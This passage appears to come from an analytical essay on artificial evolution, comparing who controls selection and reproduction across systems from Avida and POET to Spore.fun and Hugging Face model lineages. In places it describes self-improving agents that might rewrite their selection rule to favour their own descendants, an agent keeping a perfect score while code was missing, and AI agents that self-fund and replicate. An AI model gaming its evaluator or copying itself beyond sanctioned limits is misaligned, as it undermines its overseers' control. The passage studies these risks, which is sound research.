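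The ecosystem reading has some support. The requirement that a child can still edit code is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, and an agent's own skill affects how often its children meet it. Suppose two agents have the same score and the program draws each once. If 80% of one agent's children work and 40% of the other's do, the first can expect twice as many working children. Benchmark scores don't cause this difference. Avida's programs also had to copy themselves successfully, whatever bonuses they had earned. Boudry is therefore right to include "largely" in his account of what the benchmarks determine.

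Hyperagents make the variation operator more heritable but leave control of selection almost unchanged. The only change to the parent-selection formula is its midpoint, which is now the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50%. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks gets a first factor of 0.5 when the best three average 40%, but only 0.12 when they average 60%. Its chance of becoming a parent now depends on its rivals, as in Hillis's experiment, but the researchers' formula still determines how the comparison affects that chance.

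Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator and parent selection fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety and to prevent gaming. In preliminary work, they let the system modify parent selection, and they consider such extensions feasible. These extensions would be a much larger step towards an ecosystem than a better coding tool would be. If an agent could rewrite the selection rule for the whole archive, it could favour its own descendants, which would then spread regardless of their scores. This would depend on who decided which version of the rule to use.

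### Choosing how to search without choosing the target

Lo and Zhao's mathematical model separates control over variation from control over selection. Imagine birds that can nest on high or low ground. In a wet year only high nests produce young, and in a dry year only low ones do. Let p be the probability of a wet year and f the fraction of a lineage that nests on high ground. If each successful bird has m offspring, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a wet year and m(1 − f) in a dry one. Its expected logarithmic growth is

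log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If 60% of years are wet, the best lineage puts 60% of its nests on high ground, because a lineage that put them all there would die out in the first dry year. Any other f costs the lineage

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in growth per generation. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the cost is 0.081, so the lineage typically falls behind the best one by about 8% per generation.

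Now suppose that the climate changes, and wet years go from 40% to 60%. One bird in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with f = 0.6, and the rest have f = 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

- **Darwinian evolution:** Neither lineage changes its behaviour. The rare, better-adapted lineage has to outgrow the common one.
- **Lamarckian evolution:** The common lineage also learns, closing a fixed share of the gap between its f and 0.6 in each generation, and its offspring inherit the result.
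- **Agent-directed evolution:** Before learning, the common lineage generates several variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap. An external evaluator keeps the one closest to 0.6.

In the simulations, learning closed 10% of the gap per generation and a variant closed at most half of it. The population eliminated 99% of the lost growth in about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution and 22 under Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough, and the model assumes that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target.

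In this model, the agent chooses how many variants to generate. More variants always speed up adaptation, but each one adds less than the last. If each variant takes resources to generate, the agent does best to generate fewer when it learns quickly or when even a good variant can make little progress. The agent does not control how the evaluator compares variants, so evolution can be "agent-directed" in this sense even when the fitness criterion is entirely the designer's, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

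Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target, such as f = 0.5 when the best value is 0.6. The common lineage soon settles near 0.5, where R is 0.020 and about a quarter of the original loss remains. Generating ten variants instead of one gets the lineage to the wrong value faster but does not reduce the remaining loss, while the evaluator records steady progress.

The population still recovers, because how many young the birds actually have does not depend on the evaluator. The rare lineage that kept f = 0.6 has more young on average and eventually takes over. But its advantage is now only about 2% per generation, so it would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one bird in 10,000 to half the population. If no such lineage existed at the start, nothing in the model would correct the error.

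The Darwin Gödel Machine has no equivalent of those real offspring. Its researchers' scores guide the search and help decide which agents become parents, so an agent that solves the real problem but scores lower has no other way to get ahead of higher-scoring agents. In the experiment on invented tool calls, the agent without markers kept its perfect score, and the researchers had to find the missing code themselves.

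## Spore.fun and open model lineages: selection outside the laboratory

In Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, language-model agents could have offspring only if strangers bought cryptocurrency from them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent's reproduction does not depend on anyone outside the experiment. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun for four months, analysing 17,214 posts by the first agent, tracing transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewing core developers. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier, simpler system, without language models, that ran on a test network in 2022.

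### How a Spore.fun agent lives and reproduces

Each agent is a program that calls a large language model, stores its conversations in memory, and controls its own wallet and an account on X. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides the agent's code and keys even from the owner of the hardware. Its life has four steps:

1. The agent launches a meme coin, a token whose price depends mainly on public attention, and keeps some of the supply.
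2. It posts on X to attract buyers and pays for its computing from its wallet.
3. If its coin reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent can reproduce. Its offspring receive its genome, a file of settings such as how often to post, with random changes.
4. If the coin misses that threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself and any remaining money goes to a common fund.

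The valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the total number of tokens, not money the agent holds. Each agent kept 10% of its tokens, according to 0xjs, who wrote about the project for the crypto press in its first week. At the threshold, this share would be worth $50,000 on paper, and less if the agent sold it all at once. The agents therefore made money mostly by selling their own tokens to speculators, not by working for customers.

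Spore.fun's developers chose the valuation of an agent's coin as the selection criterion and set the threshold, but they did not specify which behaviour would meet it. Suppose one agent posts careful market analysis and its coin reaches $300,000, while another posts insults and its coin reaches $600,000. Only the second reproduces, though no code favours insults. Traders' reactions thus played the role that the list of rewarded tasks plays in Avida. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the selection pressure as coming from the external environment and not from predefined benchmarks, which is only partly right because the developers set the criterion and threshold in advance.

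### Fourteen agents in five generations

| Generation | Agents | Average offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By 18 May 2025, only the founder was still alive. Its coin was valued at $1.1 million, compared with the $40 million that 0xjs reported in the first week.

Market conditions changed during the run, so the falling numbers don't show whether the agents improved or got worse under selection. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" at first that the coins of the second generation, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost immediately, but that enthusiasm later faded. Fourteen agents that all depended on the same market are too few to separate good settings from good timing. Hu and Rong say that the run was short and did not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

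The most striking difference between agents was in their memory of conversations on X. All of them used the same language model, and Adam and Eve had identical genetic code, although the rules called for random mutations. When a developer proposed adding traits from the community to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its bloodline, while Eve posted in favor of the idea. Hu and Rong interpret these posts as the output of one model working from two different memory logs, not as evidence of intentions.

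Tong then wrote a memo that set different rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch their coins without protection against predatory traders. Eve's would accept proposals from people and reserve fixed shares of their funds for particular uses. A difference that began in memory could now pass to offspring, but only because a person had turned it into rules. Hu and Rong call the split "a form of cultural speciation", which seems too strong a term for a disagreement between two agents.

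### What people did for the agents

People intervened often, even though the project's first commandment was "AI must be created only by AI". The clearest case involved "snipers", traders and bots that watched the agents' public wallets. When a parent launched a coin for its offspring, snipers immediately bought the initial supply and left little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", presumably meaning the first attempted launches, since the founder outlived every other agent.

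The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Users who had bought the others complained. In the next version, the agent launched candidates one after another, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and announced a coin only once the buying looked normal.

Hu and Rong compare this arms race to Tierra's. But Tierra's programs evolved their resistance to parasites, whereas in Spore.fun people noticed the problem and wrote the solution.

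People also shaped the variation. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how holders of a parent's tokens voted to decide the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. Online trolls found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. The developers had a kill switch, and X could limit or suspend any account, no matter how well the hardware protected the agent's code.

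### Later agents that have to pay their way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that existing technology already makes it feasible for agents to earn money, pay their own costs and replicate, provided that their expected revenue covers those costs. To replicate, an agent must do more than break even. For example, an agent that earns $70 a month, spends $60 and needs $50 to start a copy can afford one copy every five months. If its monthly costs rise to $75, it needs a sponsor to survive, and the sponsor then helps decide which agents continue.

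The boldest claims come from Automaton, which the engineer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. An Automaton agent pays for its servers from a cryptocurrency wallet and can use its profits to fund a copy of itself. "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," Wen writes in the project description. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes the launch site's claim that the first agent was already earning and improving, but notes that the project relies on existing models such as Claude and GPT. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains how the copying is supposed to work but gives no figures for income or offspring. Without such figures, Automaton is better evidence of what people want to build than of selection.

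On iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, users create agents that need tokens to keep running and go dormant when they run out. The agents soon became known for emailing researchers to ask for paid work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) gives the company's own count of more than 81,000 active agents in late September. According to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* (2026), 173 agents had gone dormant that month for lack of money, about 0.2% of the company's total. One agent, Wren, had enough left for five days and had earned nothing.

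The founder of iLands estimates that users still buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia. An agent's survival therefore depends more on its owner's willingness to pay than on its own income. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that the founder presents the platform as a test of whether agents can evolve in a real economy. However, users create the new agents. A profitable agent may last longer than an unprofitable one, but it can pass on its advantage only if it also has offspring.

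*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest and best-documented project. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks, each with a monthly budget, and an agent counted as dead if its budget ran out. The paper reports a first external income. It also reports that people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The experiment concerns how individual agents persist, not how a population changes over generations.

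A network can have many agents but little copying. Ye et al. (2026) studied EvoMap, a network on which agents publish assets for other agents to reuse. Of 1.5 million assets from 128,000 agents, only about 30,000 (2%) were ever reused.

### Family trees of open models

Models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, form lineages even though nobody set up the site as an evolution experiment. People can download a model whose weights have been published there, fine-tune it on their own data and upload the result for others to fine-tune. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the site's records of 1.86 million models to reconstruct family trees, some of which reach nearly 40 generations.

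One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivative models. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised, or compressed to use less memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants, and both are fine-tuned.

Each new branch reflects somebody's choice. One person may need a model small enough for a laptop, while a company wants a licence that lets it sell the product and a student picks whatever the tutorial uses. Together, these choices determine which models have many descendants, although no single designer specifies the result. (Whether selection by so many people counts as natural selection is disputed.)

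A model can be popular with users but have little reproductive success. A compressed model, for example, can run on thousands of laptops and have no descendants. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most children.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata (such as licences, languages and tasks) and the documents that describe each model, but not the weights. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation should produce the reverse, because each sibling differs from the parent only by its own changes, while two siblings differ from each other by both sets of changes.

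Sibling models can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if they change in the same direction. Suppose a company releases a model under its own licence and lists five languages. Two users independently fine-tune it for English and choose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The two new models match each other in language and licence, and differ from their parent in both.

| Trait | Usual direction of change | What the records show |
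|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones | 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs differ, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Task | From basic processing, through text generation and translation, to classification | 23% of pairs differ, and 95% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Language | From many languages to a few, usually including English | Derivatives list far fewer languages |
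| Documentation | From long descriptions to short, standard ones | The parent's description is about twice as long, and about 30% of derivatives mention automatic generation |

Some of the new licences may violate the terms of the original. Laufer and colleagues take this to suggest that pressure for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. They also caution that uploaders do not always state a model's parent, and that changes to Hugging Face's forms and tools can alter the metadata even when the models stay the same.

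They call these one-way trends "drifts", though in population genetics drift means random change. The trends are not evidence of selection either, because they can occur even when all models have the same number of children. Suppose every model has exactly one child, 15% of the children of restrictively licensed models switch to a permissive licence, and none switch back. Starting from only restrictive licences, 56% of models would have permissive ones after five generations, entirely because the people fine-tuning the models changed the licences.

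Researchers could test for selection by checking whether permissively licensed models have more descendants than otherwise similar models with restrictive licences. The published trends come from comparing parents with their children, so they don't show whether this is true.

### The weakest condition in each case

| Question | Spore.fun | Open models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | Traders, through the price of each coin | No one overall, though each developer judges models for a particular purpose |
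| Who makes the copies? | The agent's built-in code, once its coin reaches the threshold | People who fine-tune, compress or merge models |
| Who removes variants? | The agent's built-in code, or the developers' kill switch | Usually no one, and neglected models simply have no descendants |
| Where do resources come from? | Money from traders | Developers' time, data and computing |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Yes, including how agents attract buyers, but not the threshold | Yes, including how useful a model is as a parent, but people still make the copies |

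Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that some AI models copied themselves in contained tests in 2025 and 2026, though Anthropic says that no fully autonomous replicator exists today. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls such copying "not yet a consequence of evolution", but says it could lead to the ecosystem scenario the three describe. Copying only makes a population larger unless the copies inherit differences that affect their success.

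Heredity is the weakest of Lewontin's three conditions in Spore.fun. The agents differed, and some had more offspring than others, but there is no evidence that successful parents passed on their success. The best-documented difference, between Adam and Eve, was in memories that were not part of the genome.

Heredity is much stronger among open models, because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights. Differential reproduction is the condition for selection that they meet least clearly. Some models have far more descendants than others, but this may have little to do with traits they can pass on. For example, a famous company's release attracts attention that a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of it does not inherit.

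Miconi's test for Evosphere could show whether prolific models on Hugging Face tend to have prolific offspring. A positive result would not identify the trait responsible, and models might pass the test only because they share a popular ancestor.

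## Does open-ended evolution need endogenous fitness?

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. Life on Earth is the standard example. Taylor (2015) writes in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* that artificial systems tend to reach a nearly stable state rather quickly and then produce no qualitatively new innovations.

Many artificial life researchers have seen designer-specified fitness as an obstacle to open-ended evolution. Taylor cites Packard and Miconi as holding that avoiding an explicit fitness function is a key ingredient of open-ended evolution. Ray held that selection by a simulator's criteria could never be as creative as natural selection. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, call purely artificial selection fundamentally inadequate for evolving ever more complex systems.

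Some of them hold a weaker form of the view. Channon and Damper do not rule out new behaviour in a system with a fitness function. Miconi's *Evosphere* (2008) describes the contrast between creative nature and restrictive fitness functions as a common suggestion, then refines it.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fixed score can reward only what it measures.
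2. Once a population contains the best variants by that measure, selection produces nothing new.
3. Organisms that interact keep creating new ways for one another to succeed, so their evolution does not run out in this way.
4. A designer's rule cannot supply such changing opportunities, so open-ended evolution needs endogenous fitness.

A fixed score can measure a very wide range of things, though it rewards only what it measures. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) discusses Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, which uses a standard hash function as its fitness function. The hash function turns any input into an arbitrary number, so it can score a single entity or a group of neighbouring entities. With 1,000 kinds of entity, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 167 million possible groups of three. The function never changes, but it can select among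 far more things once groups form. Because the scores are arbitrary, however, a high-scoring group isn't better at doing anything.

Selection by a fixed score does not always stop. Selection for sorting ends once a network sorts every list, because Hillis's parasites can do nothing against it. A score for the largest number has no end point, because a larger number always exists. But that kind of evolution only produces larger numbers, which Taylor would call innovation of the "more-of-the-same" variety. He reserves "creative" for changes such as the first use of sound or light, flight, or the evolution of many-celled organisms from single cells.

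### Systems that settle down without a score

Most systems with endogenous fitness stop innovating, although they should continue if interacting organisms kept creating new ways to succeed. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) compared two such systems with the fossil record. In Evita, self-copying programs on a grid compete only on how fast they reproduce. In Bugs, one of a line of models that Packard began, agents search for resources, reproduce when they have stored enough and die when they run out.

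The resources in Bugs lie in three-by-three blocks of squares. Agents on a block survive by jumping through a fixed cycle of its squares, and a cycle of *n* squares has room for at most *n* agents. Blocks with longer cycles therefore hold more agents and send out more offspring. At least three major improvements spread during the first fifth of the run. After that, genotypes replaced one another at random because none did better than the rest.

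To compare simulations with fossils, Bedau and colleagues added up how long each existing genotype, or each family of fossil organisms, had lasted so far. Three genotypes that have lasted 100, 40 and 10 steps give a total of 150. The total grows when successful types persist and when more of them coexist. In two sets of fossil data, the larger covering 7,111 families, the total grew faster than linearly with time. In the simulations Evita and Bugs, it showed no long-term trend. Control runs with random births and deaths had negligible totals, so selection was affecting which genotypes lasted in the normal runs.

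These results show that endogenous fitness is not sufficient for open-ended evolution. They are weaker evidence about the role of interaction, because organisms in Evita and Bugs hardly interact except by competing for space and resources. Bedau and colleagues thought richer interaction was the main thing missing, since organisms in nature constantly create new niches for others. They doubted that larger or longer simulations would behave differently. They also acknowledged that the fossil record might show only an early phase of growth, like the start of a Bugs run.

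Tierra does have rich interactions. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of its programs by estimating how much of their code affects how they behave towards other programs. An instruction adds no complexity if it could be replaced by any other without changing this behaviour. Over a run of six billion instructions, in which processor time was proportional to program length, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared a little over halfway through had a complexity of 34. This was one run, and Standish notes that complexity might need longer to build up in the unused code.

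### Why interaction can run out

Taylor explains such results by the kinds of interaction a system permits. Tierra allows parasitism, but its programs never become food for one another. A program needs no raw material to copy itself, and it cannot remove instructions from a neighbour to build its offspring. In nature, organisms have to obtain matter from their surroundings, often from other organisms, and one species can live on another's waste. PolyWorld's agents do compete for food, but their genes cannot add to the seven kinds of behaviour that Yaeger programmed.

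Taylor suggests that new kinds of interaction could evolve if parts had several properties. A part that evolved to move a limb might also respond to light. If responding to light later became useful, selection could turn the part into a simple eye, even though nobody had designed a sensor.

His 2015 paper lists five requirements that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient:

- individuals that reproduce robustly
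- a medium that permits a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions
- individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves
- mutations that lead to other viable individuals
- a drive for continued evolution

The absence of a fitness function is not one of them. Endogenous fitness might provide the selection pressure for continued evolution, but a population under that pressure can still have no new forms to evolve into.

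Interaction can also prevent complexity from growing. Miconi (2008) argues in *Evolution and Complexity* that an arms race need not make both sides more complex, because a simple opponent can often exploit a complex one's weak points. He gives the example of cancer cells in dogs and in Tasmanian devils that evolved into single-celled parasites that pass from animal to animal. These parasites are very successful and much simpler than the multicellular animals they came from.

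Miconi gives three conditions for a sustained rise in maximum complexity. The system must be able to generate arbitrarily complex, well-adapted designs. The search method must not impose a hard limit on complexity. More of the possible steps must lead to successful designs of equal or greater complexity than to designs that would make the ones they came from unsuccessful. Suppose ten possible mutations of the most complex organism would produce successful offspring at least as complex, and two would produce a parasite that wipes the organism out. Complexity should then tend to rise. If the numbers are reversed, it probably won't, because the intermediate designs disappear before anything can build on them.

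Miconi's conditions do not require endogenous fitness. His last condition is even a reason to be wary of it, because when fitness depends on other organisms, a successful design can later fail. A fixed score avoids this problem, but it can trap a population on a design that every small change makes worse.

Geb is the most favourable case for the view that interaction sustains evolution. Packard and colleagues report later experiments in which Channon increased the size of Geb's world and the limit on neurons per agent together. The agents' maximum complexity also rose, but only logarithmically. If doubling both adds ten units of complexity, for example, the next ten units require doubling them again. This suggests that Geb is not stuck at one level of complexity, but that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to raise it.

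### Searching for novelty

Kenneth Stanley and his collaborators attacked the problem from the other side. They kept a program that decides who reproduces and changed its criteria. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search, which copies variants that behave differently from those seen before. The novelty of a variant *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in behaviour:

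ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The μᵢ are the *k* nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier variants. Suppose *k* is 2 and each robot's behaviour is the point on a line where it stops. A robot that stops at 10, and whose nearest neighbours stopped at 9 and 12, has a novelty of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A robot that stops at 30, and whose nearest neighbours stopped at 10 and 12, has a novelty of (20 + 18)/2 = 19. The second robot gets more offspring than the first, even if the goal is at 8.

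Selecting robots by how close they finished to the goal solved a maze with dead ends near the goal in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40. Selection by distance kept rewarding robots for entering the dead ends, whereas novelty search gave little reward to a robot that stopped in the same dead end as its predecessors. Some ancestors of the successful robots first had to move away from the goal.

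So a designer's rule can reward behaviour that the designer has not foreseen, and the variants it favours can keep changing. But the designer still decides what counts as a difference. If the rule compares only final positions, a robot that reaches a familiar spot in an ingenious new way gets no credit. A new behaviour also may not be an adaptation to anything. In a world without walls, robots could stop in new places for ever without learning to do anything else. OMNI's language model was meant to solve this kind of problem.

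### Passing a test without being ranked

Minimal criterion coevolution removes the ranking. Jonathan Brant and Stanley introduced it in a 2017 paper, *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, with one population of mazes and another of neural networks that steer robots through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The program takes parents from each population in turn, so a network that solves ten mazes gets no more turns to reproduce than a network that solves one. It adds offspring that meet the criterion and removes the oldest members when a population is full.

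In a single run, the method produced many different mazes, including increasingly complicated ones, along with networks that could solve them. It chose parents without anyone having to define how one maze or path differed from another, although it did divide each population into species to preserve variety.

The mazes in Brant and Stanley's system started out simple, so some of the rise in complexity may be due to chance, as in Yaeger's lockstep runs. The criterion matters in this system because it removes mazes that no network can solve, which keeps the difficulty of the mazes close to what the networks can handle.

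In Chromaria, a world that Lisa Soros and Stanley presented in 2014, the environment helps determine which creatures reproduce. The creatures, called Chromarians, have evolved colour patterns and neural networks that control their movements. To reproduce, a Chromarian must settle in a place where the colours beneath it match its own closely enough. Its body then becomes part of the ground. If a mostly red Chromarian with a little blue settles on red ground, it adds some blue, and a descendant with more blue may be able to settle there. The program takes settled Chromarians as parents in turn, without ranking them.

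Soros and Stanley built Chromaria around four conditions that they proposed as necessary for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce.
- New individuals must create new opportunities to meet it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- There must be no limit in principle on their size and complexity.

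When they broke some of these conditions, evolution became less productive, and they took this as support for the list. The evidence comes from only one world, so a condition that matters in Chromaria may not be necessary in others.

Chromaria is close to the boundary between designer-specified and endogenous fitness. Its creatures choose where to settle, and earlier creatures supply much of what later ones need. But the designers made matching the ground's colours a fixed condition for reproduction, and no Chromarian can evolve another way to qualify. The energy threshold in Bugs is also fixed, but an agent that feeds better can pass it repeatedly and leave more offspring, whereas a Chromarian gains nothing from matching the ground more closely than the rule requires.

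### New obstacle courses under an old score

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, shows that even an ordinary performance score can serve a changing set of problems. Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019 with two-legged simulated walkers and obstacle courses made of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It begins with one easy course and one walker, then repeats three steps:

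1. An evolution strategy improves each walker on its own course, using a score for making progress without falling.
2. Courses whose walkers do well enough produce altered copies. The program discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefers the most novel of the rest.
3. The program tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

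The last step lets a walker learn a useful skill on a course that nobody would have chosen for training. One walker on flat ground had learned to move forward on one knee. Its descendant learned to stand upright to get over stumps, and when returned to the flat course, it walked faster than the original. POET eventually solved courses that an evolution strategy could not solve by training a new walker on them directly.

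POET contradicts the claim that only endogenous fitness can supply changing opportunities, because its scoring rule stays the same while the courses that walkers must cross keep changing. The designers still fix the types of obstacle, the walkers' bodies, the limits on difficulty and the number of courses. A course can acquire a wider gap or a taller stump, but not water to swim through, so by Taylor's standard the changes are still more of the same.

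Under a broader definition of open-endedness, the source of fitness is irrelevant. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict them. They are novel if a prediction model fixed today gets worse at predicting later products, and learnable if seeing more of the history improves the predictions. Random noise on a screen is not learnable because studying it doesn't help the observer predict it, and a ticking clock soon stops producing anything novel.

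The definition does not mention fitness, reproduction or evolution. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended within its narrow domain, although it always trains to win under the same rules. Under their definition, open-endedness does not require endogenous fitness. But Packard and Ray were interested in the continuing creation of new adaptations, and a system could meet this definition without producing any.

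### Genesis: taking the score away

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed external fitness scores from an evolving population in stages and measured whether evolution continued. In each of 12 runs, 512 agents evolved for 10,000 generations. A run counted as sustained if, by the median measurement, at least 10% of genome changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs passed, significantly more than with four comparison methods, including novelty search. Complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on Sharma's measure in all seven, so evolution was active but did not meet her stricter test for open-endedness.

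Seven successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 81%, and Sharma gives a slightly wider range. A more basic problem is that fitness in Genesis is still largely designer-specified. Agents must stay within limits on energy and genome size, and the program then chooses survivors by comparing agents on three measures the designer selected, which are energy efficiency, ability to gather resources and stability of interactions. The program doesn't combine these into a single score. One agent beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

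Genesis also keeps an archive of old genotypes and puts some of them back when novelty falls too low. This could make evolution look more active than it is, especially if changes restored from the archive count as having lasted. Sharma does not say whether they do. Another mechanism tightens or relaxes the limits to keep 70–90% of the agents viable. Without either one, the share of failed runs rose from 42% to more than 90%, so the activity evidently depended on two regulators that the designer had built in.

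A second experiment tested whether agents would evolve further if they could change their surroundings. In ten runs, they could release a lasting chemical into nearby squares. In ten sham runs, the same action used the same energy but released no chemical, which separated the effect of the chemical from the effect of the energy used to make it. After 50,000 generations, the chemical had built up as intended, but the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both groups.

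Sharma concludes that writable environments alone do not break through the limit on complexity, but her results support a weaker conclusion. Her main measure of complexity was 0.00 in both groups, far below the earlier plateau of 140 to 155, so these populations never came near the limit that the chemical was supposed to help them pass. The agents did not respond to the chemical at all, so it could not create new opportunities for them.

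In a third experiment, Sharma protected new kinds of agent from immediate competition, and the real and sham groups began to differ in genome size and number of species. The result comes from two random starting points and 500 generations, and she treats it as preliminary. All of the work is by a single author.

### Four versions of the question

Saying that open-ended evolution needs endogenous fitness can mean that it needs to have no goal, no ranking, no copying done from outside the system, or rules that can themselves evolve. The systems combine these features differently.

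| System | Goal set by the designer | Ranking of variants | Who makes the copies | What changes during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | None | By novelty | The program | Which behaviours count as new |
| Minimal criterion coevolution | Solving any one maze | None | The program | The mazes |
| Chromaria | Matching the ground | None | The program | The colours of the ground |
| POET | Walking well | By score on each course | The program | The courses |
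| Bugs | None | None | The program, when an agent has stored enough | Which agents compete for resources |
| Tierra | None | None | The programs | The other programs |
| Genesis | Three measures of performance | By comparison on all three | The program | How strict the limits are |

Novelty search, which ignores the goal, found maze-solving robots more reliably than search that rewarded progress toward the goal, so pursuing an objective can get in the way of reaching it. POET shows that rewarding progress need not have this effect if the problems keep changing. A single fixed goal is therefore a poor basis for open-ended evolution. This is a reason to change or abandon the goal, but not to let the organisms control reproduction.

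Minimal criterion coevolution and Chromaria suggest that populations can keep producing new variants without a ranking. A ranking does not necessarily prevent this, since novelty search and POET both rank variants and still produce new ones. Removing the ranking is not sufficient either, because Bugs has none and still settled into random drift.

The evidence that open-ended evolution requires self-copying is weaker than Ray's argument would suggest, and no experiment described here shows that it does. Tierra's programs copy themselves, but they eventually produce only neutral variations. In the Z80 experiments, populations solved more polynomials when the system copied the programs than when the programs copied themselves. Self-copying may still matter for other reasons, such as letting new methods of reproduction evolve.

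The least tested version of the question is whether the rules themselves must be able to evolve. It is also the closest to what Taylor means by creativity. His *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness. Roughly, a system can explore possibilities its rules already allow, expand the set of possibilities using familiar kinds of parts and interactions, or introduce new kinds. POET and Tierra mostly do the first. The evolvable processors in Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv's programs changed little, so allowing the rules to evolve is not enough either.

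Biological evolution is the only undisputed case of large-scale open-ended evolution, and its fitness is endogenous. But it also has an enormous population, a rich chemistry in which matter passes from one organism to another, and a history of about four billion years. A single example with all of these features cannot show which of them are necessary. Researchers can vary the features separately in artificial systems, but no such system, whether its fitness is endogenous or designer-specified, has innovated for long enough to count as a clear success.

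Sharma plans to test rules that change by evolving the physics of 100 simulated worlds, including how fast chemicals spread and how much energy enters. Worlds would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. If this works, the agents might live in worlds whose laws nobody wrote, but Sharma would still be selecting those worlds for complexity.

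## Which features hand reproduction to the evolving systems

Endogenous fitness results from several design choices that often go together, but an experimenter can make some without the others. The table compares the eight cases, using one system for each, in rough order of how much control the designer keeps.

| System | Who scores the variants? | Who makes the copies? | Who removes variants? | Where do resources come from? | What can heritable traits change? |
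|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The designer's function | The program, by score | The program | A fixed number of places | None of these |
| Hillis's sorting networks | Rivals' test lists, under Hillis's rule | The program, by score | The program | A fixed number of grid places | The tests that rivals face |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers' benchmarks | The parent, when the program picks it | The program, which discards broken children | A fixed number of iterations | How many children work |
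| Avida | The system, from the researchers' reward list | The programs | Newborns that take their cells | Processor time, with extra for tasks | Copying speed and share of processor time |
| Spore.fun | Traders, under the developers' threshold | The agent's built-in code | The built-in code, or the developers | Traders' money | How agents attract buyers |
| PolyWorld, once self-sustaining | No one | The program, when two agents mate | Hunger, attacks and old age | Food that grows, and dead agents | Lifespan, and energy given to offspring |
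| mEDEA robots | No one | A built-in program, after a random draw | A fixed lifetime, or lack of energy | A fixed number of bodies, and food in some runs | How many robots a genome reaches |
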